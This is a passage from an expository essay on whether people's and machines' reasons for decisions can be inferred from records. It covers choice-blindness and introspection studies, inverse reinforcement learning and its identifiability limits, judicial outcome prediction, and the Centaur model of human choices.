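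In Sweden, Johansson, Hall and colleagues produced a related effect in people who had not had brain surgery (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

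After the researchers excluded two people who saw through a clumsily performed trick, 354 swaps remained. People noticed only 46 of them (13 per cent) at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included every swap that anyone claimed, in an interview afterwards, to have noticed. People noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted such a trick.

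Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotional involvement between the reasons people gave after a swap and the reasons they gave for their real choices. Some reasons fitted only the face the person had rejected. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Such a reason must be a rationalisation, because it cannot have guided a choice of the other face. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues counted these as unquestionably truthful. That seems too strong, since someone can remember the smile correctly and still be wrong about whether it was the reason for their choice.

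Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the reverse effect, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action. People evidently work out what they have chosen partly from what they did and what is in front of them.

Neither experiment shows that most everyday reasons are inventions. Choosing the prettier of two strangers has no consequences, and few people think it through. The participants also had no reason to suspect a trick, and Johansson and colleagues were sure that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. The 2005 study does show that nobody can tell a true reason from an invented one by how confident or detailed it sounds.

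### Conditions for a reliable report

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon tried to specify when people's accounts of their own thinking can be trusted. Simon was one of the founders of AI research, and the two treated the mind as a system that processes information. On their theory, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. They can do this by thinking aloud during a task, which need not change their thoughts much. People who are asked about something they never attended to can only infer it, and these inferences cause the errors. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson had asked about influences that nobody had paid attention to, such as the position of the stockings.

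The delay before people report their thoughts also matters, because memories of particular thoughts fade and, after many similar tasks, people tend to describe how they work in general. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) reported an experiment in which people who thought aloud while making decisions generally revealed more about the steps involved than people who reported afterwards.

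Ericsson and Simon also explained why some answers are better evidence than others. If someone who has solved a puzzle merely agrees that he broke it into smaller goals, he could be guessing. If he immediately names the goals, and they fit the puzzle and the other evidence about how he solved it, he is more likely to be remembering the solution. Many loan officers could say "I was worried about seasonal trade" about many bakeries. If an officer says that he compared the August repayment with last July's sales, and the file is open at that page, he is probably remembering what he did.

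However, Ericsson and Simon accepted that in many activities people may have no direct access to their motives and reasons, or no access at all. If the officer deliberated about August, he should be able to report it. But if he refused out of habit after hundreds of similar files, he may have had no thought about August to remember, even if August is why he formed the habit.

### How accurately people report what they weighed

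*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent test. Each participant made 100 choices, each between two options with nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. After choosing, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to describe it.

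The researchers then estimated from the choices how much each attribute had counted. The standard model, like Freedman and Toni's formula for language models, gives each attribute a weight, and the person chooses the option with the higher weighted total. But people often simplify by looking at only one attribute, giving equal weight to all the attributes they care about, or counting which option is better on each attribute and ignoring by how much. The researchers fitted versions of the model for these shortcuts and their combinations. Only 40 per cent of participants used the standard model without shortcuts. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own choices.

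The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report accurately. Excluding these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about the method they had used to choose. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it completely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

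Decision scientists had expected a lower correlation for the choices of homes. The average prediction among 147 of them was 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

People might still have been inferring their weights from general theories about what matters in a home, or from watching their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson had said they would count a report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than an observer's. Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 observers all the choices of one earlier participant and paid them according to how accurately they identified that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. People therefore knew something about their choices that a motivated stranger could not work out from the same evidence. This knowledge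 may have come from introspection, but it could also have come from memories of earlier choices or private theories about themselves, and Morris and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate. The choices were also artificial, since people could see which factors to consider from a table listing nine attributes. A loan officer who is harsher with applicants who have foreign names has no such table, and he may have a motive not to notice or admit what he is doing.

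These results are compatible with the stocking survey because Morris and colleagues asked about considerations that people had been shown and were trying to weigh, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that hardly anyone would regard as a reason for a choice. People seem to be fairly good at reporting their motivating reasons when they have deliberated about clearly presented options, but poor at reporting the other causes of their decisions.

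### Stated reasons and the standard for machines

A stated reason is therefore evidence about the motivating reason, and it can be good evidence when the person reports it honestly soon after a deliberate choice. It is weaker when the person gives it long afterwards, decided out of habit, or has something to hide, as Kennedy's aides did about the missiles in Turkey. Language models learn from text that contains all these kinds of report.

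Researchers who test machines should not use people's stated reasons as the answer key either. Suppose a system correctly says that a shopper chose a pair of stockings because of its position in the display, but she insists that she chose it for the knit. A test scored against her answer would mark the system wrong. It would also give full marks to a system that had only learned what shoppers usually say.

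The standard for knowing why somebody made a decision also has to be one that people can meet. If it requires listing everything that contributed to the decision, machines fail it, but so did nearly everyone in the stockings study. Even if the standard required only the exact method someone used to compare the options, more than half of the participants in each of Morris and colleagues' studies would fail it for their own choices. Applying such a standard to machines shows only that decisions are hard to explain.

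A defender of the remark can reply that fallible access to one's reasons is still very different from having none. Even Nisbett and Wilson granted that people have private knowledge of what they were paying attention to and what they intended. A person's account of their reasons can be somewhat inaccurate and still depend on what those reasons were. Someone who infers the reasons from what usually motivates people may be more accurate in most cases, but will be badly wrong in unusual ones. If the loan officer refused the baker because his brother's bakery had gone bankrupt, the officer can probably say so, whereas somebody who knows only what usually worries loan officers would never guess it.

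*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a definition of introspection that makes this difference precise. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps cause the report. By this definition, the officer has introspective access to his worry if the worry leads him to mention it. The patient who explained the shovel had no such access to the snow scene, however confident he sounded.

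The reply is sound, but it gives the officer an advantage over other people, including his manager and any future historian, as well as over machines. This kind of access may not be unique to people, either. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained language models on choices that followed randomly generated attribute weights, without showing them the weights. The models could then report these weights in some detail, and further training made their reports more accurate. For the officer's reasons, however, a machine is in the same position as Morris and colleagues' observers, who worked out a good deal about how strangers had chosen their homes from only a list of 100 choices.

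## Inferring goals from observed choices, 2000–2026

The observers who studied a stranger's 100 choices of homes had to infer what the person wanted from what they chose. Economists and computer scientists have tried to turn this kind of inference into a calculation. Their methods start from an outcome record and some assumptions about how people choose, so they help show how much such a record can reveal about people's reasons.

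The American economist Paul Samuelson began this work in 1938 with a theory he later called revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another. According to the theory, her choice reveals that she prefers the basket she bought, and if she is consistent, she will not buy the other one when she could have either. An economist can check this from prices, budgets and receipts without asking her anything. But the receipts show only how she ranks the baskets, not why. She may have bought tea instead of coffee because she likes it, because her doctor advised it, or because her sister was coming to visit.

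The theory also assumes that people choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this as an approximation that often works, but point out that people can fail at something achievable without wanting to fail, as when a student misses the last train.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many decisions make sense only as steps towards a later goal. In reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo used when it trained by playing against itself, a program receives a numerical reward for certain results and learns to earn as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, then computer scientists at Berkeley, defined the problem and proposed three algorithms for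 it.

They wanted to find a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent wants. They called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes in its introduction to the method. For example, if a road is closed, someone who knows where a driver wants to go can make a good guess about what she will do, but someone who knows only that she turns left onto that road at the church cannot.

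Suppose a person can be in any of several states, such as places, and has the same set of actions available in each. Number the actions so that action 1 is always the one she takes. Her behaviour is the best possible for a reward function R if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for being in each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under action 1 and action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for such tables. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward she can expect from each state onwards if she carries on as usual. The condition therefore means she could never expect to gain by taking another action once and then returning to her usual behaviour.

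Many different rewards can satisfy the formula for the same choices. In an invented example, a woman can spend each hour at home or in a café, and she always chooses the café. The formula then requires only that the reward for the café be at least as high as the reward for home. Café and home rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, as do 100 and 99, or even 0 and 0. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, whatever the person does. But this solution is useless because it makes every other behaviour optimal too.

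Ng and Russell regarded this ambiguity as a key issue. They suggested choosing the reward function that puts the observed behaviour furthest ahead of the next best alternative, with a limit on the size of the rewards and a penalty that keeps them small. In the café case, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, a weak penalty gives the café a reward of 1 and home a reward of −1, while a strong penalty gives both 0. The woman's behaviour is the same in both cases, so how much she appears to want the café depends on a setting the programmer chose.

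More observations do not solve this. Komanduru and Honorio calculated how many observations a program needs if it must estimate the probabilities in the tables P₁ and Pₐ from data. With n states and k actions, the number grows in proportion to n² log(nk), provided some reward function makes the observed behaviour strictly better than the alternatives. With that many observations, the program will very probably find a reward function that would produce the behaviour, but many other reward functions would produce it too.

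In an activity such as driving there are far too many states to list, so programs use a weighted sum of features instead:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + …

The features φ might be the car's speed and its distance from the nearest pedestrian, and the weights α represent how much each matters to the driver. The program starts with random weights and works out how a driver with those weights would behave. It then adjusts the weights so that the real driver's recorded behaviour scores as far above the predicted behaviour as possible, and repeats both steps.

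A program can learn to drive well by observing a driver without finding out what the driver wanted. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

### Guessing where a dot is going

Ng and Russell's approach produces a single reward function. Someone who watches a stranger cross a car park usually has several destinations in mind and thinks some of them more likely than others. Three cognitive scientists at MIT, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled this kind of judgment with Bayes' rule:

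P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The probability of a goal, given the agent's actions, is proportional to the probability of those actions for an agent with that goal, multiplied by the goal's prior probability. To estimate how probable the actions would be, the program plans its own route to each goal and assumes that the agent usually, but not always, takes the best route. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected value, here the negative of the remaining route's cost, and β represents how reliably the agent picks the better option. If one action saves two steps compared with another, the agent is nearly three times as likely to choose it when β is 0.5, and about 55 times as likely when β is 2.

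This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation, and Baker and colleagues describe it in those terms. It is also close to Dray's advice to historians, since the program works out what would have been the thing to do given each possible goal.

To compare the program with people, the researchers made 99 short animations of a dot moving across a grid towards one of three goals, marked A, B and C. They told 16 participants that the dot was an intelligent alien and asked them to rate how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. Every grid contained a wall, which sometimes had a gap. When the dot went around a solid wall, participants thought A and B about equally likely. When it made the same movements around a wall with a gap that offered a short cut to B, they thought B much less likely, because they took into account that a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

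In another experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the dot had been heading for earlier. In a third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule based only on the last step. The table shows the correlations.

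| Assumption about the dot | Present goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may want to stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version in each experiment matched people's judgments very closely, but in the first experiment the simple rule did almost as well because most paths led fairly directly to one goal. The third experiment is better evidence for inverse planning. People judged whether a detour was deliberate, and they became more confident that it was when the dot passed through the same spot from several starting points, a pattern the simple rule could not reproduce. No version was best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suspected that people choose which kind of goal to infer based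 on the behaviour they are watching, which their program did not yet do.

The correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy. The dots had no goals of their own, since the researchers had designed their paths, and a program that made all the same mistakes as people would score perfectly. The experiments do show that a calculation can reproduce some human judgments about goals in detail. A program without fellow feeling reached almost the same conclusions as people, which challenges the view, which Dilthey's remark of 1894 might suggest, that inferring a goal always takes fellow feeling.

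However, Baker and colleagues gave the program a lot of information at the start, including the three candidate goals and the penalty for each step. They also assumed that the dot could see the entire maze, so it could not be mistaken about where the walls were. A loan officer's possible goals are not listed in advance, and his motivating reason may include a mistake, such as the belief that bakeries lose trade in the summer.

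### Different wants, same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless. Adding 10 to every reward or doubling all of them does not change which option is best, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days was warmer.

Other ambiguities disappear once circumstances vary. If the café closes for a week and the woman spends her days in a library that serves no coffee, she was probably looking for somewhere to read. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that an observer can recover, up to a constant, the rewards of an agent whose choices are somewhat random by watching it pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about the future. Randomness helps because an agent that sometimes takes the worse option does so more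 often when the difference is small, so the frequencies show how strong its preferences are. A perfectly rational agent always takes the better option, however small the difference.

Without such variation, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart from each of several common kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between two courses of action. They also analysed when this ambiguity matters for the intended use of the learned reward function.

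Often a program does not need to identify the exact reward function behind the choices it observes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a program that only has to find the best behaviour can use any reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. That is enough for an engineer who wants a robot to make good coffee, but not for someone who wants to know why people acted as they did, because two reward functions that recommend the same action can correspond to quite different reasons for it.

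*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) expresses the limit in a single equation. Let f be the process that turns an agent's rewards into behaviour, and let R* be its true reward function. The learner observes only f(R*), so the most anyone can reasonably ask is that it finds some R_H with

f(R_H) = f(R*).

The article is about agents who do not discount future rewards by a constant γ. For example, many people would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. Someone with a constant γ would not reverse their preference in this way, because both choices involve waiting one extra day for ten extra dollars. A program that assumed a constant γ would therefore have the wrong f for these people and could draw the wrong conclusions about what they want.

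### A rational agent and its exact opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without knowing f. They model a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which covers everything that turns wants into behaviour, including habits, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. They also assume the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

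Any reward function is consistent with any behaviour if the observer can freely choose the planner, the process that turns goals into actions. A loan officer who refuses a loan might want anything, provided that his planner always produces a refusal whatever he wants.

A rational agent and its exact opposite can make the same choices. Suppose a perfectly rational loan officer wants to protect the bank's money. For a risky application, he assigns 1 to refusing and −1 to lending, picks the higher number and refuses. Now suppose a saboteur wants to ruin the bank. He assigns −1 to refusing and 1 to lending, but he is so incompetent that he always picks the lower number, so he also refuses. He will make the same decision as the loan officer on every other application.

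The proof works for any planner, rational or not. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The two minus signs cancel, and someone with the opposite wants and the opposite planner behaves in exactly the same way in every situation.

The saboteur seems a much more complicated explanation than the loyal officer, but Occam's razor gives little reason to reject it. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Adding a short instruction to reverse both signs turns a program for the loyal officer into one for the saboteur, so the two are almost equally simple.

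Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the sensible one. One is that the officer wants nothing and mechanically carries out a list of decisions. Another is that his only wish in each situation is to do exactly what he does. Both require little more than a list of his behaviour, while a sensible explanation must also specify where he falls short of what he wants, and by how much. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. To explain one buyer's offer for chocolate, an observer would have to separate what the chocolate was worth to him from what the irrelevant number had added, and the number's effect may differ for wine.

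Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the saboteur explanation is about as simple as the loyal officer explanation, and the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They argued only informally that a sensible explanation must be more complex. But the saboteur result alone is enough to support their main conclusion, since a preference for simplicity doesn't help to choose between two equally simple explanations.

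Opposite wants can lead even ordinary people, not just the far-fetched saboteur, to the same action if their beliefs differ. In an example from the article's appendix, Alice has a very strong poker hand and must call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing as if he held it. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her rewards in these cases are exact opposites. Someone who could follow her thinking would see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, in practice, people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that doing this already means assuming a good deal about what people are like.

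People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which observed behaviour cannot supply, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, though some are beliefs about what people are usually like. One might be that hardly anyone tries to ruin their employer and fails every time. The result supports the claim about method only if machines cannot have such assumptions. Programmers can write some of them in, as Baker and colleagues did, and a language model can probably learn many more from what people write about each other. Writing is also behaviour, and a model that learns from it must in effect assume that writers often mean what they say. A child who learns what people want from what they tell her relies on the same assumption.

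### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Inverse planning needs a list of possible goals and an estimate of what a person with each goal would do. Researchers can provide both for mazes, but for most human decisions nobody can write a complete list in advance. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a language model to supply both. The model generates hypotheses about what an agent wants and estimates, from the agent's point of view, how probable each action would be under each hypothesis. After the agent acts, the program updates the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule.

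In one study, an agent looks for lunch in a set of connected rooms with three restaurants. At first it can see only the Chinese restaurant, which is open. It walks through two more rooms, from which it could have gone to an open Mexican restaurant, and finds the Japanese one closed. Then it turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. The most sensible conclusion is that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, although a record of its meals alone would suggest that it prefers Chinese food.

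GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, wrote 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5 per cent. Over ten runs, the combined method raised the probability of the sensible conclusion to 48.4 per cent. When Gelpí and colleagues asked the same model for the probabilities directly, it gave this conclusion 1.2 per cent. When prompted to reason step by step, it gave only 11.9 per cent. Two more elaborate prompting methods made the model more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, because the agent had ended up there.

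In another version, the Japanese restaurant was open, but the agent turned back anyway. The combined method then put the probability of a strong preference for Japanese food at only 0.3 per cent. It gave 41.8 per cent to three hypotheses in which the agent had no settled favourite, for example that it chose whatever was most convenient.

GPT-4o supplied the estimates in every case, so the improvement did not come from a better language model. It could apparently judge what someone who wanted Japanese food would do next, but it failed to combine such judgments properly when asked for a conclusion. Newer models may need less help with this. Like the dots in the maze, the agent had no real tastes, so the study tested whether the method draws reasonable conclusions, not whether it finds a person's actual reason.

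Engineers have begun to use language models to help robots infer people's goals. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a system for a person and a robot who build something together but see the target construction from different sides. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares the prediction with what the person has done so far. The system also treats what the person says as evidence. It uses the resulting probabilities to plan the robot's next move and to guide its conversation with the person.

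### Fear of default or a cap on loans

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the reason for a person's choices can be inferred from a record of them. Another loan officer has refused ten large loans in a row. He may fear that large loans will default, or he may be following head office's cap on loan size. Before looking at his decisions, an auditor considers both explanations equally likely.

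If each explanation predicts a refusal with probability 0.9, which allows for occasional exceptions, the probability of ten refusals is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under either explanation. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so the odds stay at 50:50 however many refusals are observed.

Then head office lifts the cap. If the officer fears defaults, he will still refuse each application with probability 0.9. If the cap was his reason, he will now judge each application on its merits and refuse about half. He refuses the next five.

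- Fear of default: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590
- The cap: 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031

The ratio is about 18.9 to 1, so the probability of fear is 18.9/19.9, or about 0.95. The first refusal after the change would have raised it to 0.64.

The calculation supports one part of the claim about data, because the officer's reason could not be identified from his refusals while the cap was in force. But it also counts against the claim that outcome records leave out reasons in general. The full list of fifteen decisions is still an outcome record, and together with the date head office lifted the cap, it provides good evidence about the officer's reason, although nobody wrote that reason down.

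An intervention made the difference by changing one consideration while the others stayed the same. The inferred reason can then be used to predict what the officer will do under the new rules. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already demonstrated this use of inverse planning in a simpler setting. The bank could make such a change deliberately, for instance by exempting one branch from the cap, but sometimes the existing files contain the necessary variation. If the cap was 50,000 dollars, an officer who was afraid of large loans would probably have refused many applications for 49,000 as well. Kennedy chose the blockade only once, so his reasons for that choice cannot be tested this way.

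Background knowledge also affects the result, because the starting odds of 50:50 were an assumption. If the auditor knows that nine in ten officers at this bank refuse large loans only because of the cap, the same five refusals raise the probability of fear to just 0.68. Knowledge of how banks work also suggests explanations the auditor has not yet considered. For example, the officer might refuse large loans out of habit, with probability 0.9 whether or not there is a cap. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the fifteen refusals leave fear at 0.49, the same as habit. The figure of 0.95 was correct only if the reason had to be either fear or the cap.

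The officer's testimony can help identify his reason even while the cap is still in force. Suppose he writes to a colleague that head office has left him no choice. If he would write this with probability 0.8 when the cap is his reason and 0.2 when it is not, the message alone raises the probability that the cap is his reason from 0.5 to 0.8, which ten refusals could not do. The same statement to a disappointed customer would be weaker evidence, because blaming head office is convenient whatever his real reason is. If he would say it equally often in either case, the auditor would learn nothing from it.

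For some purposes, the bank does not need to know why the officer refuses large loans. While the cap is in force, both explanations predict that he will refuse nine in ten, and a program that forecasts his decisions without inferring any goal can be just as accurate as one that infers his goal. But if the cap was his reason, that program's forecasts will fail as soon as head office removes the cap.

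## Models that predict human decisions, 2016–2026

Researchers have tried to forecast the rulings of real courts in this way, without inferring the judges' goals. Courts make a useful test because judges publish their reasons, so anyone can compare what a program used to predict a ruling with the grounds the court gave for it.

### Predicting what judges will do

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained a program on the text of 584 of that court's cases. The cases concerned torture and degrading treatment, the right to a fair trial, or respect for private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of them, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The program counted words and short sequences of words, grouped those that appeared in similar contexts into topics, and learned how strongly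 each counted for or against a violation. It correctly predicted the outcome of 79 per cent of the cases it had not seen in training.

Predictions based only on the part of the judgment that describes the circumstances of the case were 76 per cent accurate on average, while those based only on the legal arguments were 62 per cent accurate. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. That would be a finding about judges' motivating reasons, but 360 of the 584 cases had no section of legal argument, so the lower accuracy may only be due to missing text.

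A more serious problem is that the court itself wrote the description of the circumstances and published it with its decision. Judges who have concluded that a prisoner suffered degrading treatment have good reason to mention the size of his cell. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might have tailored the facts to the outcome. They expected the effect to be limited, because the court mostly relies on the findings of national courts and the parties seldom dispute the facts.

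Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, describe a comparison that Medvedeva and other colleagues made using cases from the same court. The best program had an F1 score of 0.92 when it learned from the facts in final judgments, and 0.64 when it learned from summaries that the court had published before deciding. (F1 combines the share of violations a program finds with the share of its predicted violations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Medvedeva and McBride also reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found only 12 that used information available before the judgment. In their view, the other studies mostly identified outcomes that the courts had already reached.

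*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) avoids this mistake by predicting each term of the US Supreme Court from 1816 to 2015 using only earlier terms. The program averaged the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. Its inputs were coded variables, such as which justice was voting, the issue, the court the case came from, and how often the justice had voted to reverse lower courts and in which political direction.

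The program correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of the court's decisions and 71.9 per cent of the justices' votes. Always guessing the most common result of the previous ten terms would have been right 67.5 and 66.2 per cent of the time. The program, which used two centuries of data and some 1,500 columns of variables, was therefore better by about three percentage points for decisions and six for votes. It did less well against such simple rules after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

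Katz and colleagues' program never receives a legal argument. If a justice has usually voted to reverse liberal rulings, it may predict that she will do so again, and the forecast is the same whether her reason is her politics or how she reads the Constitution. An earlier program used even less information. According to *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on settling disputes with language models, it ignored what the case was about and predicted 83 per cent of individual votes from how the other eight justices voted in the same case and how all nine had voted before. This method is no use for forecasting, since it requires eight of the nine votes, but it clearly shows that a program can predict votes accurately without using the justices' reasons. Justices hardly ever vote for a ruling because eight colleagues did. Those eight votes help predict the ninth because all nine justices heard the same arguments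 and some of them tend to think alike.

Later systems that use only information available before the decision are usually right between 60 and 80 per cent of the time. Medvedeva and McBride list one that reached 67 per cent using plaintiffs' claims, one that reached 61 per cent using complaints, and one for the Supreme Court that reached 74 per cent using, in part, the oral argument. Another Supreme Court program added data on the weather and news trends and reached up to 79 per cent. The weather may cause some decisions by affecting judges' moods, or the program may have found a coincidence, but no judge would give the weather as a reason.

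A single score can also hide a strange pattern of errors. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) reports that a leading program scored 75 out of 100 on outcomes that widened the scope of the law but only 10, worse than random guessing, on outcomes that narrowed it.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to measure how much programs depend on hindsight. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which rules on matters such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. A language model extracted a one-line description of each claim and a summary of the facts from the judgment. Each program used these texts to predict whether the worker would win, lose, or get some other result, such as an order for more evidence. Legal experts who made the same predictions from the same texts scored about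 51 out of 100, while the best program, which counted three-word phrases, scored 62.

A language model then picked out 200 of the program's 5,000 phrases that seemed to give away the result, such as "claimant failed to". A program that had only those 200 phrases still scored 56, more than the experts, but a program trained without them scored 61.6, almost as much as the original.

Watson and colleagues conclude that programs use such shortcuts when they can but do not need them. That is probably too optimistic, because the list of 200 phrases is unreliable. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with the language model on only 53 per cent of them. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like the ordinary name of a type of wage claim. Some of the 200 phrases may therefore be legitimate information, and some phrases left in may still reveal the outcome. The contest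 with the experts is also less impressive than it sounds, since it shows that a program is better than lawyers at detecting a result in a text written after the result.

### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Centaur is meant to predict what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words, whereas a court program learns patterns from only one institution. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. To create a dataset called Psych-101, they collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. A typical session contains the instructions and then, for each trial, what the person saw, what she chose and what happened next.

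Training left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added about 0.15 per cent as many new ones. The procedure adjusted only the new parameters, to make the participants' actual choices more probable. It did not train the model to predict the rest of the text. Training took five days on a single processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the others. For every choice, the model gives each option a probability, and its score is the average of

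−ln P(the option the person chose).

Lower scores are better, and tossing a coin between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. The 14 specialised cognitive and statistical models, each built by psychologists for a certain kind of task, scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the option the person chose, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

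The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because it could read all of a participant's earlier choices in the session and adjust to that person, whereas each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. Perhaps more surprisingly, plain Llama, which had never been trained on these experiments, came close to models that psychologists had designed for them.

Centaur also did well on experiments that were missing from its training data. One was a familiar game about spaceships looking for treasure on other planets, retold with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. In another, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs, while the closest experiments in the training data had two. Centaur scored 0.42, and the specialised model, with parameters from a two-option version, scored 0.98, not much better than guessing. Centaur also beat Llama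 on logical reasoning problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of Psych-101.

In some economic games, participants had tried to predict the moves of either another person or an artificial player. Centaur predicted the human moves correctly 64 per cent of the time and the artificial player's only 35 per cent of the time, much as the participants had done. Its failure with the artificial player was a good sign, because it showed that Centaur had not simply become good at predicting any sequence.

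Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur captures human behaviour across many domains, but not that they have explained that behaviour. They leave it to future research to turn the model into a unified theory of cognition.

Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits. People typically manage about seven because their short-term memory is limited. Centaur does not have this limit, so when its answers in memory experiments look human, it must be for some other reason. The researchers could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond.

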